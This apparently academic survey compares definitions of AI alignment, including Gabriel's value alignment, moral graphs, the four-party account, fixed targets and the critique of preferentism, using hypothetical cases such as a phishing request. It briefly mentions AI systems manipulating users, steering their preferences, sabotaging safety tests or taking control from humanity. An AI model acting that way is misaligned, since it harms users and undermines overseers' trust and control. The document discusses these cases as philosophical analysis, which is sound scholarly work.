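An agent aligned with a person's interests promotes whatever is objectively good for that person. Tom's assistant would decline to plan the near-fast and suggest regular meals, even if a fully informed Tom would still want to starve. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about what rationality requires. Most accept that well-being includes health, nutrition, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth.

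Many people would first object that this assistant is paternalistic. Gabriel partly answers this by counting autonomy as a component of well-being, but the definition leaves open how much autonomy Tom keeps, and whether the assistant may quietly make his portions larger. Gabriel's own objections mostly concern other people. Stealing, for example, may be in the thief's interest. Suppose a clinic has one free appointment with a dietitian, and Tom could get it by exaggerating his symptoms. This might be best for Tom, but a sicker patient would miss out. An agent that promotes interests also has to know whose interests count, including those of animals and people not yet born, and it may overlook things that matter apart from anyone's interests, such as the natural world.

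Gabriel's last target is values. An agent aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Gabriel describes values as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad", but argues that in practice people can align AI only with beliefs about value. Engineers therefore don't need to know whether moral facts exist. If they align AI with moral principles, they also don't have to choose just one of the earlier targets. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, require a robot to obey orders unless this would harm a human. Tom's assistant might follow a principle of helping adults pursue their own goals unless this would seriously damage their health or cheat other patients.

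Gabriel also gives the example of John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which says that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. Tom's diet mainly harms Tom, so an assistant that followed Mill might warn him and then write the plan. Both assistants would be aligned with values, even though one would refuse Tom's request and the other might grant it.

### Why Gabriel looks for fair principles

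Gabriel distinguishes two levels of ambition. Minimalist alignment means aligning AI with some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. Maximalist alignment means matching the correct or best set of values across a whole society or the world. A minimally aligned assistant would keep its user out of danger, while a maximally aligned one would also have to do what was best for the user and fair to everyone else. Gabriel considers minimalism a sound starting point, because single-mindedly optimising almost any measure could hurt people. But a safe, reliable system might still fall far short of what is best, so people may eventually need to aim for more than that.

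Gabriel rejects the idea that philosophers should find the true moral theory and engineers should program it in, for two reasons. First, the major Western theories all have implausible implications in some cases or leave too much undecided, so none of them is likely to be the whole truth. Second, even someone who found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else, because, as the philosopher John Rawls argued, reasonable people will go on holding different beliefs about value. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it.

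Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. This is in some tension with the maximalist ideal, since a principle can be fair and widely accepted without being correct.

Gabriel considers three ways of finding such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. For instance, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Almost everyone accepts a right to protection from violence, but this offers little guidance to an assistant that plans meals. Rights to food and health care would offer more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals.

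Published codes of AI ethics might provide a consensus too. A 2019 review of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. However, these words meant different things in different codes, companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and rule out actions that benefit nobody. They would perhaps also want human control, and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In Tom's case, they would have to consider that they might be Tom, or somebody who is fasting for religious reasons and doesn't want constant warnings.

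The remaining approach is to combine people's actual views. Gabriel doubts that AI systems should continually add up everyone's preferences. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every rule for combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable. Gabriel is more hopeful about using votes and public discussion to settle high-level principles, because people would then have actually endorsed them. But organisers would still have to choose a voting rule, and that choice can decide the winner, as the red and blue example shows.

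LaCroix objects that a fair procedure would not resolve misalignment on its own. Developers might encode the agreed principle badly, outsiders might be unable to check the encoding, and people with more power or expertise would probably influence the procedure more than others. The risk of bad encoding barely weakens Gabriel's argument, which leaves encoding to the technical side of alignment. Unequal influence is a more serious problem, because it could make the principles themselves unfair. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) develops the concern with fairness into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

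### Whose definition of "ought"?

The phrase "as defined by the individual or society" leaves open whose definition counts. Suppose Tom asks an assistant to plan a dangerous diet. He believes that what he eats is his own business, but most people in his country think that AI should never help anyone follow such a diet. The assistant does what it ought to do as Tom defines it if it writes the plan, and as his society defines it if it refuses. Gabriel recognises this problem and asks who has the right to decide.

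The search for fair principles suggests that society should normally make the final decision. Gabriel and Ghazavi say this more directly, calling for "social value alignment", which requires AI systems to embody principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives they affect. That rules out leaving the decision entirely to Tom, although a society could endorse letting people decide for themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) instead proposes aligning a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of what an assistant should be.

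A whole society can also be wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, most people might have said that an AI system should help catch people who escaped. Gabriel doesn't consider such a system satisfactory. Developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where those practices have wide support, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people today may be making similar mistakes. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on a moral standard that the society itself has not defined. Gabriel's definition therefore needs a further condition specifying which societies' definitions count.

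### Values as criteria for choosing

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) agree that AI should be aligned with values, but complain that Gabriel defines values "in vague terms that are hard to operationalize". They quote his description of values as natural or non-natural facts, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two replies to Tom. They argue that people must be able to understand a value, use it to judge a model's behaviour, and reconcile it with other values. Public consultations don't always produce values of this kind; one produced the statement "The AI should be fun".

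The complaint is slightly unfair to Gabriel, who proposes aligning AI with principles based on people's beliefs rather than directly with moral facts. But Gabriel doesn't work out any principle in enough detail to guide a conversation like Tom's, so the account as a whole is open to the same complaint.

Klingefjord and colleagues start instead from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a good talk. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it matters to them beyond the practicalities of the choice. Klingefjord and colleagues then define a value as a set of such criteria that people often attend to together in a certain kind of choice, and they write each set on a "values card". This separates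 values that people call by the same name. One person's honesty might involve admitting the limits of their evidence, while another's might involve noticing how their words could be misunderstood.

They collect and compare values in three steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks people what an AI model should pay attention to when it answers a difficult question, and turns their replies into values cards.
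2. People read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about somebody who moves from one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser.
3. If a majority says yes, the new value ranks above the old one in that context. Together, these rankings form a "moral graph", in which a model could look up the wisest value for its situation.

For Tom, the graph might show that when someone may be harming themselves, it is wiser to ask what is troubling them than to list the pros and cons of different diets.

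Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who refused to do his homework, and the weapons carried by rioters on 6 January 2021. The result had 85 values and 100 rankings, with only one small cycle, in which values rank above one another in a circle. After seeing where their own value ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair.

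That is impressive for questions as divisive as abortion, but GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have swayed the participants. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that the method might work less well in other cultures. Participants also judged whether values were wise to apply to their question, and approved of 38.2% of the values people had given for that question and 38.3% of those given for a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But the figures would look the same if the cards were too general to distinguish one question from another, which is much like their complaint about Gabriel.

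The moral graph also doesn't settle whose values count. A majority of participants decides which values are wiser, but someone must first choose the participants. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Klingefjord and Gabriel co-wrote, recommends a broader family of such structured models of value and describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

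## Whether "aligned" states a fact or a moral judgement

Suppose Neil asks an AI assistant to write emails that seem to come from a bank, so he can collect pensioners' passwords and empty their accounts. The assistant understands what he wants and does it well. It is aligned with Neil under a descriptive definition, which makes alignment depend only on facts about a system's behaviour and what some party wants or values. It is misaligned under a normative definition, because calling a system aligned then implies that it acts as it ought to.

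Descriptive definitions treat "aligned" like "legal", and normative definitions treat it like "just". A practice can be legal in a country and also wicked, but nobody can sensibly call a practice both just and wicked.

A definition of alignment is normative only if it endorses the standard it uses, so one that refers to people's moral beliefs can still be descriptive. For example, whether an assistant does what most Norwegians believe is right is a factual question, and someone who thinks most Norwegians are wrong could still accept the answer. Gabriel's definition of value alignment is hard to classify. It sounds descriptive because it refers to doing what one ought to do "as defined by the individual or society", but Gabriel also wants limits on what an oppressive society may ask of AI.

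### Two verdicts on malicious use

Ji and colleagues write that malicious use "might not be considered a failure of alignment", because a system that follows a malicious user's intentions is aligned with that user, though it is still a serious threat to society. Shortly afterwards, they describe such use as effective alignment with people whose intentions are bad, "but without alignment with universally held human values".

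The two statements use different targets. The assistant matches Neil's intentions and violates values that nearly everyone else holds. Both statements can be descriptive, since which values people hold is a matter of fact. But if Neil sees nothing wrong with robbing pensioners, the value he violates isn't universal, and Ji and colleagues say that universally consistent values may not exist. If they mean that robbing pensioners is wrong no matter who approves of it, the second statement is normative.

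Their one-sentence definition doesn't decide between these verdicts, and they leave the practical problem to policies that keep AI aligned with the public interest.

### Alignment among four parties

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google, wrote the chapter on value alignment in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They argue that alignment is a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits the user when asked to, in the way the user expects. Neil's assistant meets this condition but is not aligned overall, because an assistant should be "loyal but not too loyal" to its user.

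The chapter names eight kinds of misalignment. In the first six, the system disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, while in the last two it harms somebody without favouring anyone.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | User | The system manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| AI system | Society | The manipulation has a social cost, such as misinformation |
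| User | Society | The user dominates other people with the system's help |
| Developer | User | The system manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | A profitable system creates undue risk or weakens valuable institutions |
| Society | User | The system unduly limits the user's freedom for the sake of national security |
| Nobody | User | The system breaks and hurts the user |
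| Nobody | Society | The system is unfair in a way that helps no one |

Neil's emails belong in the third row. The fourth and fifth rows cover cases that a definition with one user and one machine tends to miss, such as an app that keeps people scrolling because the developer sells advertisements.

The list deliberately leaves out some combinations. If strong privacy protections please users but deprive the developer of valuable data, Gabriel and Keeling say the system may be aligned but not commercially viable. They also see nothing wrong with a user thwarting the AI system's goals, because they assume the system has no moral standing. They don't list a system that favours itself at its developer's expense, for example by sabotaging safety tests. But they allow for further kinds of misalignment, and such sabotage would usually endanger society too.

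The word "disproportionately" makes the account normative. An assistant that gets its user the last concert ticket leaves somebody else without one, but Gabriel and Keeling accept that an assistant may be partial to its user. Distinguishing this from Neil's case requires a view about what each party is entitled to. Gabriel and Keeling think intuition is often enough to decide this, and that principles from a fair public process should settle the remaining cases. On their account, an assistant must avoid all eight failures to be aligned, but they leave open whether that is sufficient.

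### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

*A Matter of Principle?*, the 2025 paper that Gabriel wrote with Keeling, makes those principles the target of alignment. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems affect many people besides their users, and developers owe all of these people a justification for how the systems operate.
2. These people hold different beliefs about value, so a justification that relies on one contested set of beliefs will not do.
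3. Aligning AI with intentions, or with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, provides no such justification. It also gives too little guidance when several parties have a stake in what the system does.
4. People who disagree about values can still accept principles that come from a fair process.
5. Those principles are therefore the right target.

The 2024 chapter gives more detail on the third step. An assistant that answers a question honestly may reveal someone else's secret, and the three goals don't determine what it should do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests that weighing the benefit to one person against the harm to the other may be the wrong method for the developer to use, because people have a right to privacy. Conflicts also arise within one person, as with Tom's diet.

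*Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats people's preferences as evidence about alignment but not as "its final standard". It calls for a procedure to distinguish legitimate disagreement from preventable harm. Neil's preference for other people's money would count as evidence of what he wants, but it wouldn't justify the assistant in helping him.

Christiano proposed intent alignment to mark off one research problem, and accepted that a system could be aligned in this sense and still do damage. The definition was never meant to justify the system's conduct to third parties, so its failure to do so is no objection to it. The objection does apply to people who treat intent alignment as an account of how AI should behave, and some company statements about "aligned" products can easily be read that way.

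The fourth step has attracted more direct criticism. Großmann agrees that a fair process is a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but says this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That may still be progress, because people who will never agree about religion often agree to be bound by the same election, though they may argue about the voting rule.

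It is also unclear how a fair process should treat claims of unequal strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose an assistant has one clinic appointment to give to two patients, and the first patient's claim is three times as strong as the second's. Always choosing the first patient gives the weaker claim no weight. A lottery with chances of 75% and 25% would respect both claims, but it would sometimes turn away the patient with the stronger one. People who agree that claims deserve fair treatment may disagree about which method is fair.

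The process might also end without agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which also calls for principles that people could agree on, argues in response that people can influence which agreements are feasible. It also sees reason to hope that they will at least negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes. Such negotiation would probably cover Neil's fraud, but it would help less with questions like assisted dying, on which people disagree reasonably and deeply.

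According to MINT Research's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three current training methods: crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI (in which a model learns from a written list of principles). They concluded that none gives a morally controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. If Gabriel and Keeling's definition requires a real public process, perhaps no existing chatbot is fully aligned, and nobody could say exactly what an aligned one would do.

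A hypothetical process would avoid the wait. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that Rawls's thought experiment is appealing because people behind the veil can't favour themselves, so they have to judge on general grounds. It adds that the public can scrutinise a principle more easily than a dataset of thousands of separate choices. But nobody has actually agreed to the result, and people who reject it may not care what they would have chosen behind a veil.

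### The case for a descriptive definition

Several philosophers use descriptive definitions. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) defines the alignment problem much as Christiano does, and argues that, given a clear account of alignment, we can already find cases of misalignment in existing systems. This is an advantage over definitions that depend on a future agreement. Testers can check whether an assistant followed Neil's instructions without first settling any ethical question, although it is harder to find out what the assistant was trying to do.

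Descriptive definitions also let research continue while people disagree about morality. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the source of Anthropic's three goals, describes alignment at its most general as the degree of overlap between two agents' rankings of outcomes. For example, Neil prefers getting the money to nothing happening, and nothing happening to being arrested, while his victim ranks these outcomes in reverse. An assistant that shares Neil's ranking agrees with him about all three pairs of outcomes and with the victim about none. A researcher can describe all of this without deciding whose ranking matters.

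The 2021 paper explicitly leaves open which rankings are relevant (preferences, wellbeing or ethical judgements, for example), whose they are, and how to combine them. It expresses the hope that progress won't require certainty about these questions, because certainty is unlikely. However, it notes that developers who train a system may have to make choices that implicitly favour some answers. For example, a product that receives Neil's request has to either write the emails or refuse, even if the definition of alignment is neutral about him and the pensioners.

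Descriptive definitions also let writers say that an aligned system does harm. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AI more capable than people "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is", and would therefore give those operators enormous power. If "aligned" meant "acting as it ought to", this warning would be a contradiction.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop the warning into a dilemma. Very capable AI that doesn't share its designers' goals might take control from humanity, while AI that does share them might help a few people do the same. They define alignment as a match between an AI system's goals and those of some group A, which could be its designers, its users or all humans. If A is small, an AI system can meet this definition and still harm everyone else.

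They then point out a limit to Friederich's argument. If A includes every being whose interests matter morally, alignment doesn't by definition permit misuse, because no such being is left out. But Neil and his victims then belong to the same group and want opposite things, so somebody has to decide how to combine their goals. The definition could specify a rule for doing so and remain descriptive, but choosing the rule is a moral decision of the kind that Gabriel and Keeling leave to a fair process.

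Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques also make misuse easier. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to someone who wants dangerous information. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but further training can cheaply remove the harmlessness, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can do this. They conclude that alignment and protection against misuse often conflict, which is hard even to express if "alignment" is defined to include that protection.

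It is easy to overstate how well alignment can be tested. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), which Dung wrote with Friederich, questions the common assumptions that alignment is all-or-nothing, mainly technical and clearly measurable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a criticism of researchers who treat alignment as a formal property and use benchmark scores in place of normative criteria. Critics call this "safetywashing". A high score may accurately describe a system, but it misleads readers who take it as moral approval.

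Using a descriptive definition doesn't make the research value-free. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that empirical alignment research is strongly value-laden and that researchers handle this badly. This view is consistent with using a descriptive definition. A doctor can measure blood pressure objectively, even though someone had to decide that it was worth measuring and what level is too high. Dung asks researchers to be open about such choices and to involve the public in examining them.

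### Fixing the target in advance

In the November 2026 paper that also criticises fair processes, Großmann says a harmful result doesn't show that a system was misaligned. Großmann wants people to set the target in advance so that others can test claims of misalignment.

Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might reasonably have counted as aligned, given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would become misaligned decades after it had acted under a definition based only on consequences. Such a definition would also need a cut-off date, because the verdict could change again if the benefits eventually outweighed the harm.

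This is a strong argument against treating outcomes as the definition of misalignment. It says less about outcomes as evidence. Suppose 1% of assistants are misaligned, and that a misaligned assistant does harm in half of its tasks while an aligned one does so by accident in 1%. After one harmful task, the chance that an assistant is misaligned is

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

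If its next task also goes wrong, and accidents are independent, the chance that it is misaligned rises to about 96%. Großmann is right that one harmful outcome can't establish misalignment, but a few can make it very likely.

A target fixed in advance can also be too narrow. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner never mentioned the vase, because nobody lists everything they don't want broken. If only written instructions count, the robot that smashed it was aligned. Großmann recognises that "intention" can include an outcome the user would have endorsed, so the owner could adopt that broader sense from the start. Keeping the vase intact would then be part of the target, but testers would have to work out what the owner would have endorsed, and hindsight may again influence their judgement. Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. They register a trial's main outcome before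 the trial begins, which stops them from choosing a flattering one later, but they still record side effects that nobody predicted.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match what a group wants now, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the group's goals change. A designer can specify a dynamic target in advance with the rule "do what the user currently wants" instead of a list of wishes. But this rule doesn't prevent a system from influencing what its users want, and it makes elaborate misuse easier because the system keeps helping a criminal whose plans change.

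Großmann doesn't think that fixing a target makes alignment sound as a general idea. Human values conflict and change, and a system may not know enough about the world to serve them. In one example, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding. Großmann concludes that alignment is either hard to test, if we infer it from results, or dependent on a contested target. The contested target is less of a problem for a descriptive definition that names its principal, because people can agree on what the principal asked for even if they disagree about whether anyone should help with it.

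However, the comparison with negligence doesn't favour descriptive definitions. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done given what was knowable at the time, which is a normative standard. A normative definition of alignment can also take into account only what was knowable then. Großmann's criticism applies most strongly to the last two rows of Gabriel and Keeling's list, because they mention only harm, but one could reword them to specify harm that the developer should have foreseen.

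*Follow the Norm* (2026) shows why it helps to record conduct and outcome separately. A system can follow a norm of honesty and do harm by disclosing private information, or break a norm of loyalty and do good by reporting fraud. For its own experiments, the paper reserves "misalignment" for behaviour that breaks a norm, does harm and has a self-interested justification. On that definition, an assistant that broke a rule for selfish reasons but hurt nobody would not be misaligned. Großmann would call it misaligned if the rule was part of the target, since a misaligned system may do no harm. If a bank's spam filter had blocked all of Neil's emails, the assistant that wrote them would have been just as aligned with him, and its conduct just as wrong.

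## The criticism that these definitions reduce values to preferences

Anyone who defines alignment descriptively needs a way to represent what people want or value, and many researchers use preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticise this practice, which they call preferentism, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, November 2024). Preferentism rests on the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy those preferences.

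Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide preferentism into four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
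4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

A researcher can hold some of these theses without the others, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two. RLHF, for example, assumes that a reward function describes the raters' choices, and then trains the chatbot to maximise it.

### Do people maximise anything?

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour know that people make mistakes, so they usually assume that people are "noisily" rational. In the most common model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option *c* depends on its expected utility:

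*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × expected utility of *c*)

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when *β* is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 5.

However, people's mistakes are often systematic. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, misjudge small probabilities, and give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. A machine using the noisy model can treat one such move as a random error, but if a beginner falls into the same trap in every game, it will become more confident that the beginner wants to fall into it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead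 model people as making sensible use of limited time and brainpower. A choice someone considered for a week is then better evidence of their preferences than one they made in a second.

Even with a perfect model of people's mistakes, their preferences would only rank options, without giving the reasons. If a rater prefers a short, honest answer to a long, misleading one, we can't predict whether they would prefer a long, honest answer to a short, misleading one unless we know whether they cared about honesty or length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore divide a decision into three stages. People evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide.

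### Two careers that cannot be ranked

The second thesis draws on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first condition, completeness, is that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The others are that preferences aren't circular, that they vary smoothly with probabilities, and that they don't change when both options include the same chance of some third outcome.

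Amina has to choose between becoming a barrister and playing the cello in an orchestra. Law offers security and a chance to help people in trouble, while music offers beauty and the company of her closest friends. She has thought about it for months and doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent, a small bonus should settle the matter, but when the law firm offers her an extra €500, she still can't choose. She prefers law with the bonus to law without it, but she doesn't prefer law with the bonus to the cello.

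No utility function *u* fits these attitudes. She doesn't prefer either career, so the two must have equal utility:

*u*(law) = *u*(cello)

She prefers law with the bonus to law without it:

*u*(law + €500) > *u*(law)

It follows that *u*(law + €500) > *u*(cello), so she should prefer law with the bonus to the cello, but she doesn't. Her preferences are incomplete, and standard expected utility theory can't represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in real people's preferences.

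Giving each career two scores would work better. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 3 for beauty, while the cello scores 3 for security and 8 for beauty. One career is better than another only if it scores at least as well on both and higher on one. The bonus raises law's security score to 8.1, so law with the bonus is better than law without it, but not better than the cello.

Defenders of completeness argue that people like Amina can be exploited. She might give up law with the bonus for the cello, since she doesn't prefer what she is giving up, and then give up the cello for law without the bonus, leaving her €500 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. One could object that an agent following this rule may end up acting just like one with complete preferences, so it is disputed how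 much incompleteness would change an AI system's behaviour.

It is clearer why AI systems should recognise incompleteness in people. An assistant that gave Amina a single utility function would have to rank the careers or treat them as exactly equal. If it ranked law higher, it might steer her towards law before she had formed a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that developers collecting training data usually make annotators choose between two replies, even when an annotator finds them impossible to compare. Asked again later, the annotator may choose the other reply, and the machine will interpret this as irrationality. A machine that is too sure of what a person wants has less reason to let them overrule it if it also models them as irrational. The paper keeps preferences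 as the target but drops the assumption that they are complete.

The second thesis has other difficulties besides completeness. For many utility functions, finding the best action takes too much computation, so even an agent with complete preferences can't always maximise expected utility. The theory also has no test for which preferences are acceptable, so Neil, who wanted to rob pensioners, could meet all four conditions.

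### Serving one person

Amina's preferences will change, so an AI system meant to satisfy them needs to know which ones to satisfy. If she becomes a cellist and discovers that she hates touring, she has learned something, and an assistant could have aimed at what she would want once she knew. But twenty years of legal work might make her care more about status and less about music without making her better informed. Russell recognises the problem in *If We Succeed* and asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

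A machine that serves a person's current preferences may also change them, as a recommender shapes its viewers' taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that adds up its rewards across all its tasks, which would give it an incentive to persuade its user to set easier ones. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a definition based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. For example, one assistant might answer Amina's questions until she chose law, while another might show her discouraging stories about musicians until she made the same choice. She would be satisfied in both cases. Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences, such as that people adapt to deprivation, also apply to this definition.

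### Serving many people

The usual theoretical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the AI system's do too, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

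*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*U*<sub>n</sub>

The theorem doesn't apply if even one person has incomplete preferences, as Amina does. It also doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi separately argued that they should be equal, but using equal weights requires a way to compare different people's utilities.

In practice, developers add up answers to particular questions, which may not measure welfare or overall goodness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. This shows what users would enjoy, but not whether developers may use the writers' work. One alternative is to give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if 95 of 100 annotators don't recognise an antisemitic phrase, the majority will rate it harmless, even though the people it targets know it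 is harmful.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a single system to satisfy humanity's aggregate preferences. They argue that the calculation would be intractable, that no developer has an incentive to be completely impartial, and that the attempt would concentrate enormous power.

### Standards for each role

They propose that an AI system should instead meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as follows:

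- It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants.
- It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person decide without pretending to know the best answer.
- It respects the values behind a request, and lets them change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and might refuse to harm them.

Such an assistant could tell Amina how barristers' careers usually develop, or put her in touch with a retired cellist, but it wouldn't recommend one career over the other. This makes the definition of alignment normative.

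Preferences still matter as evidence of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call them "proxies for our values, but not targets of alignment", and argue that RLHF already uses them this way to some extent. Annotators usually judge which reply is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. Someone who hates cooking can still judge which of two recipes better fits a request for a quick vegetarian dinner, and that choice is evidence about a standard of helpfulness. This is a generous reading of RLHF, since training maximises the reward model's score even if the score stops reflecting that standard.

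### Which definitions the criticism reaches

The criticism applies to many of the definitions because of particular words or symbols in them:

| Definition | What assumes a preference or reward function | Why the criticism applies |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | "our true preferences" | People may have no settled preference to match |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in Russell's summary | "the human knows the reward function, the robot does not" | One function has to represent everything the human values |
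| Epsilon-value alignment | *V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) − *V*<sub>policy</sub>(*s*) ≤ *ε* | Both returns depend on the human's reward function |
| Sierra and colleagues | Prf(*s*, *s*′), from −1 to 1 | Values stay separate, but 0 means indifference, so no number means "I can't compare them" |
| *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* | *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) = *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*) | The human must have a utility for every action |
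| Jiang and colleagues | Feedback "reflects the preferences and thus specifies the intentions of humans" | A ranking doesn't reveal the reason for it |
| Song | A reward "reflecting human preferences" | An ideal judge still gives each reply a single score |
| Hendrycks | "the goals or preferences of the entity that operates them" | The criticism applies only if preferences are the target |

The criticism does not apply to Gabriel's definition, under which an agent does what it morally ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this definition a step in the right direction but too abstract to put into practice. The criticism also does not apply to the account of fair claims that Gabriel developed with Keeling.

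Some definitions avoid this criticism only in their wording. Shen and colleagues aim at "human values", and Ji and colleagues at "human intentions and values". But when Shen and colleagues discuss RLHF, they use preferences in place of values. Similarly, Leike and colleagues define alignment by the user's intentions and then represent those intentions as a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept preferences as a proxy for values, but not training that treats the proxy as the goal.

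Christiano's phrase "trying to do what H wants it to do" doesn't require a utility function. If Amina has no preference between two careers, an assistant can still try to do what she wants by helping her think. But the definition does base alignment on what one person wants, whatever that is.

Preferentism is also common beyond these definitions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) builds on the criticism by reviewing 94 papers on value alignment. Of these, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 9% used principles. Utility maximisation appeared in 87%, and 79% neither defined nor described values. The sampling probably raised these figures, because Smart and colleagues looked for papers that cited four influential works on learning from human feedback. They also searched only up to 2024, so the review can't show whether the criticism has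 changed the field.

### Can preferences include morality?

Russell defends a very broad notion of preference. In *If We Succeed*, preferences are "among lotteries over complete futures", so they can include wanting a future in which people keep their promises or nobody goes hungry. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Noema reprinted, Russell uses "preferences" rather than "values" to avoid suggesting that engineers will install a morality. In the reply to Noema's editor, which doesn't address Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Russell adds that an AI system that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would already reflect plural values. If an action affected only one community, the system would follow that community's values. When an action affects communities with conflicting values, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether an AI system, the UN or a company.

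This answers the complaint that preferences leave out morality, but it makes completeness less plausible. Amina can't rank two careers, and Russell's definition requires her to rank complete futures. A notion this broad can also become empty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that nearly any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. It may also hide important differences between values and preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) puts values above preferences, so that people could adjust an AI system to their taste only within limits set by a community's values. On that view, Amina's liking for short emails shouldn't be weighed against her objection to lying.

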